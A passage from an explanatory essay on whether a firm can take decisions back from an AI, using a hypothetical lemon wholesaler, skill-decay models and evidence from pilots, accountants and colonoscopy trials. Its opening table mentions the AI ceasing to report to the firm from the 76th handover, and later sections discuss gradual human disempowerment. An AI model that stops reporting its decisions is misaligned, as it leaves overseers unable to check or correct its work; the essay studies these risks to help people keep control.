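### What the wholesaler needs in order to return

The right to switch the AI off is only one of four things the firm needs.

| What a return requires | When the wholesaler starts to lose it |
|---|---|
| Authority to cancel the AI's permission | When it signs a long contract with the supplier |
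| Skill to make the decisions | Over months and years without enough practice |
| Enough staff, and records they can use | When it lets buyers go, and from the 76th handover, when the AI stops reporting |
| Willingness to accept worse results for a while | As soon as the AI does better than the buyers |

People probably lose the willingness to take decisions back before they lose the ability or the right to. The developers who turned down METR's follow-up trial didn't want to program without AI, though they presumably still could and nobody had taken away their right to do so.

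The firm may cut staff next, because it saves money from delegation only if it employs fewer people. At $50 an hour, the $7,700 a week that full delegation saves in staff time comes to 154 hours, or about four of the five buyers' working weeks. While the firm employs all five, it can quickly go back to having them make the decisions, but its wage bill has not fallen. If it cuts buyers, it immediately loses skill that would have taken years to fade had they stayed. The remaining staff may then see that the firm no longer orders from a certain grower but find no record of why.

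Of everything a firm needs to take decisions back from an AI, the authority to do so lasts longest. Even at p = 1, the owner can cancel the AI's permission unless a contract prevents it. A manager who says "we can always switch it off" may therefore be right, but the firm may still lack everything else it needs to make the decisions itself again.

### How long relearning takes

The skill model of Huang and Vishnoi gives a rough idea of how long the climb back would be. What follows is a calculation from their equation and not one of their findings. If the firm takes back every decision (p = 0), disuse no longer counts against practice, and skill grows at the rate θ(1 − θ)². The time needed to get from one skill level to a higher one is the difference between the values of

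F(θ) = ln(θ / (1 − θ)) + 1 / (1 − θ)

at the two levels. Reaching 0.8 takes about 4.4 time units from 0.5, 7.5 from 0.1 and 10.0 from 0.01.

One unit in the table is again three months. The table also shows how long it takes to lose the skill at full delegation, with Δ = 2, and an estimate of what the return would cost. The estimate assumes an AI skill of 0.8 and a cost to the firm of $10,000 for each week at a performance loss of 1.

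| Skill when the firm takes its decisions back | Time at p = 1 to fall there from 0.8 | Time at p = 0 to climb back to 0.8 | Extra losses during the climb, compared with keeping the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 months | 1.1 years | $38,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | $231,000 |
| 0.01 | 13 years | 2.5 years | $518,000 |

Taking decisions back from the AI gets harder as skill falls, but it doesn't become impossible. A firm that waits until its buyers' skill has fallen to 0.01 needs a little over twice as long to take them back as one that acts at 0.5, but it loses more than thirteen times as much in that time, because people with almost no skill make far more mistakes and improve slowly at first.

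The main deterrent is that the AI would have done better throughout the climb. If the buyers improved past 0.8 and eventually became perfect, they would beat the AI by at most $400 a week. At that rate the firm would need almost two years to earn back the $38,000, and about 25 years to earn back the $518,000. A firm that cares only about results therefore has some reason to return early and hardly any to return late. If the buyers can never match the AI, the firm would need reasons other than results to take back control.

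Taking handovers back gradually doesn't avoid the problem. In the model, buyers with a skill of 0.5 keep getting worse until the firm has taken back 67 of the 100 handovers. To raise their skill to 0.8, it has to take back at least 89, or 67 with the slower decay rate of Δ = 0.5. Like a self-torturer who could turn the dial down only one setting at a time, the wholesaler would spend buyers' time on its first steps back and see no improvement in their skill.

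### Starting again from almost nothing

Models differ on how hard it is to relearn a skill that is nearly gone. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, someone with a skill of exactly zero never improves. This can't be true of buying lemons, since every buyer was once a beginner. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, avoid this problem by assuming that people always keep a small capacity to relearn. They still describe near-zero skill as almost impossible to escape, and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

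Park and colleagues support this with the extremely low speed at which relearning starts. But in their equation relearning speeds up as skill returns, so going from zero to 0.8 takes about a thirteenth of the time that the starting speed suggests. Their simulated recovery times vary by a factor of only 2.8, from 28 time units for people who keep a good deal of capacity to relearn to 78 for institutions that keep very little. They recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which would help either way. They acknowledge that the evidence supports the model's rates of forgetting but not yet its predictions about thresholds and recovery.

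Other people's choices can make going back even harder. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large group of people who each work with or without AI and tend to copy those who do better. They face no penalty for taking up AI, but to go back, they have to work with whatever skill they have left, which shrinks the longer they use AI.

In Lambiotte's model, where an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a group of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everybody relies on AI, however, the group goes back to working unaided only if that value drops below 0.32, at the settings Lambiotte mostly uses. Someone who tries working alone does badly at first, and may return to AI before anyone has a reason to copy them. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49, while changing the speed of forgetting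 doesn't change it.

Slower forgetting also gives people more time before they are stuck. In one simulation, Lambiotte doubles the value of AI-assisted work for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then restores the old value. Every simulated group went back to working mostly without AI after 15 time units at the higher value, but none did after 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, each unit is about a week. When people forget at a quarter of the speed, the critical length rises to about 37 weeks. Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data, so these numbers are not a sound basis for planning, but a wholesaler that accepts a discounted first year from an AI supplier has reason to ask what its buyers will be able to do when the price goes up.

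The model also bears on who should stay in practice. Two groups with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In Lambiotte's main example, the same amount of skill helps a return about three times as much if it belongs to people who still work without AI. This is an argument for keeping one of the wholesaler's five buyers off the AI entirely, instead of giving all five a little practice.

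Huang and Vishnoi's formula for a fixed delegation level supports the same conclusion when Δ is 2. Five buyers who each make a fifth of their own decisions settle at a skill of 0.11. If one buyer makes all of their own decisions and the others make none, that buyer's skill approaches 1, and they can later teach the other four. At Δ = 0.5, five buyers who share the practice evenly would each settle at 0.33, which is a better average but leaves nobody who buys well. Park and colleagues simulated evenly spread practice and found that average skill ended at 0.305 instead of 0.159 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of full skill.

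### People who had to go back

Research on real people deals mostly with forgetting. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, found that people who stopped practising lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13. It also recommends measuring what people have retained separately from what they relearn during testing. The wholesaler needs to know both. If the AI fails suddenly, the wholesaler will depend on what its buyers have retained, but if the firm plans to hand the work back to them next spring, how fast they relearn matters more.

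Airline pilots are a closer match for buyers who supervise an AI, since they stay at work while automation does much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off, but the group still scanned the instruments and handled the controls fairly well. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental work, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

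Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that found the same pattern. After four months without flying, pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations had clearly declined. That is bad news for the wholesaler, because buying is almost entirely mental work. More encouragingly, the 747 pilots' performance on the mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. A buyer who thinks about the AI's orders may therefore keep more skill than one who only watches them.

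Pilots can get back into practice quickly. AIN (2021), an aviation trade publication, quotes a speaker on pilot proficiency who had heard from airlines that pilots who flew less during the pandemic generally needed three four-hour simulator sessions to return to an acceptable level. Halldale's *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay*, a workshop report, suggests that a very experienced pilot with good handling skills needs less than one full session after weeks or even months away. These are estimates from people in the trade, and the second covers only aircraft handling.

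Twelve hours is much less than the 1.1 years in the table above. The pilots had probably lost much less skill than the buyers in the model, and a simulator lets them practise rare emergencies in an afternoon. If the wholesaler has kept its records, it could build a crude simulator from them. At three minutes each, a buyer could work through 240 past orders in twelve hours, about six weeks of one buyer's decisions, and compare each answer with what happened.

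The first days back at a task are risky. *Pilots haven't flown in months, and they're making mistakes* (Whitley and Kotoky, 2021) describes a pilot who returned after recovering from COVID-19, forgot to start the plane's second engine for takeoff and had to abort the flight. A firm that takes decisions back should therefore start where mistakes do little harm, with lemons rather than credit, even if it most wants to regain control of credit.

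A Finnish IT company went through something similar to the wholesaler's return. For *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) interviewed 16 people, most of them at the company, which had nearly 1,000 employees. For more than ten years, specialised software had kept its accounts of fixed assets, such as equipment, with almost no manual work. In 2015 the company replaced the software with a general accounting system that didn't automate this task. Its accountants had to relearn calculations the software had done for them, which they now typically did in a spreadsheet, and those involved thought mistakes were likely.

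The loss of skill had caused no visible trouble while the software was running. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later case study of automation in accounting, also concludes that neither workers nor managers may notice such a loss. The Finnish company had staff and full authority to drop the software, but it discovered the missing skill only after doing so. The study relies on what people remembered and felt, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. The software was also not AI in the current sense, and the accountants could look up the rules they had to relearn, which is harder to do with a buyer's sense of how a hot weekend affects lemon sales.

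For AI itself, the evidence on recovery is very thin. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss among doctors after the AI was removed. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often than before they had AI and three more often, as one would expect from chance. But the trial never tested the doctors without AI during the months when they were using it, so it would have missed any dip in their unaided skill that later recovered. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, also found no harm when people lost access to an AI assistant, and a modest benefit for those with less education. It tested them immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how losing access affects people who have relied on AI for years.

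To measure recovery, researchers would have to test the same people unaided before they use AI, while they use it, and several times after they stop. Nobody has done this, so there are only opinions about how to undo deskilling. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the most straightforward of the three skill harms to remedy in principle, because people can go back to the practice they gave up. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Both may be right, since practice is the obvious remedy but nobody has shown how much of it a person needs.

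The evidence from pilots and accountants doesn't cover successors who never had the skill. All 16 Boeing 747 pilots said they had received considerable training in flying by hand, so they were returning to a skill they once had. A buyer who joined the wholesaler at p = 0.9 would be learning to buy for the first time, and would need a teacher. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that even a doctor with long general experience may lack the knowledge needed for one particular kind of case. Similarly, if the wholesaler starts selling dragon fruit after the AI has taken over purchasing, even its veteran buyers will never have ordered it, so the firm can't take that decision back.

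### Temporary dependence and permanent loss

A decision that takes two and a half years and half a million dollars to reverse is painful to undo, but it is still reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* draws this distinction for humanity as a whole, using one quantity for how much influence people have at a given time and another for the probability that they will keep or regain it. People could have very little influence now and still have a good chance of recovering it. The paper adds that if a collapsed society has not recovered by a certain date, that does not prove it never will.

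By this standard, the self-torturer's first turn of the dial is already permanent, though it does him almost no harm. The wholesaler's hundredth handover may be temporary even if it does great harm. Anyone claiming it was permanent would have to explain why the wholesaler no longer had any realistic way to reverse it.

Losing a skill rarely makes delegation irreversible. People once worked out how to buy lemons with nobody to teach them, and they could do so again, though they would make some bad purchases while learning. A firm can hire new staff, and a bad enough failure by the AI could quickly make it willing to take decisions back. Authority can be harder to recover, because somebody else may hold it and gain by keeping it. If the wholesaler's contract forbids cancellation, or if no court would enforce the owner's right to cancel, waiting and practising won't help. *How Could AI Eliminate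 Humanity?* names three things that people may keep when they delegate: effective decision rights, options for replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The concern about gradual disempowerment is that people could lose all three, along with the means to demand them back.

According to the analysis, a person can also keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The wholesaler's owner might have the right to cancel at an hour's notice but never be able to use it, because rivals would take the firm's customers while its buyers relearned their trade. The loss need not be permanent, but she would need other people's help to take her decisions back. A rule that made every wholesaler keep some buyers practising their trade, for instance, would remove much of the danger.

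A firm can test how free it still is to take decisions back from an AI by doing so for a short time. Once a year, in a quiet January week, the wholesaler could switch the AI off and make all 200 decisions itself. It would learn whether the switch works, whether it has enough buyers, and whether they still know how to buy and can find the growers' phone numbers. If the managers keep postponing the test because the week would be too expensive, they are probably no longer willing to go back to making the decisions themselves.
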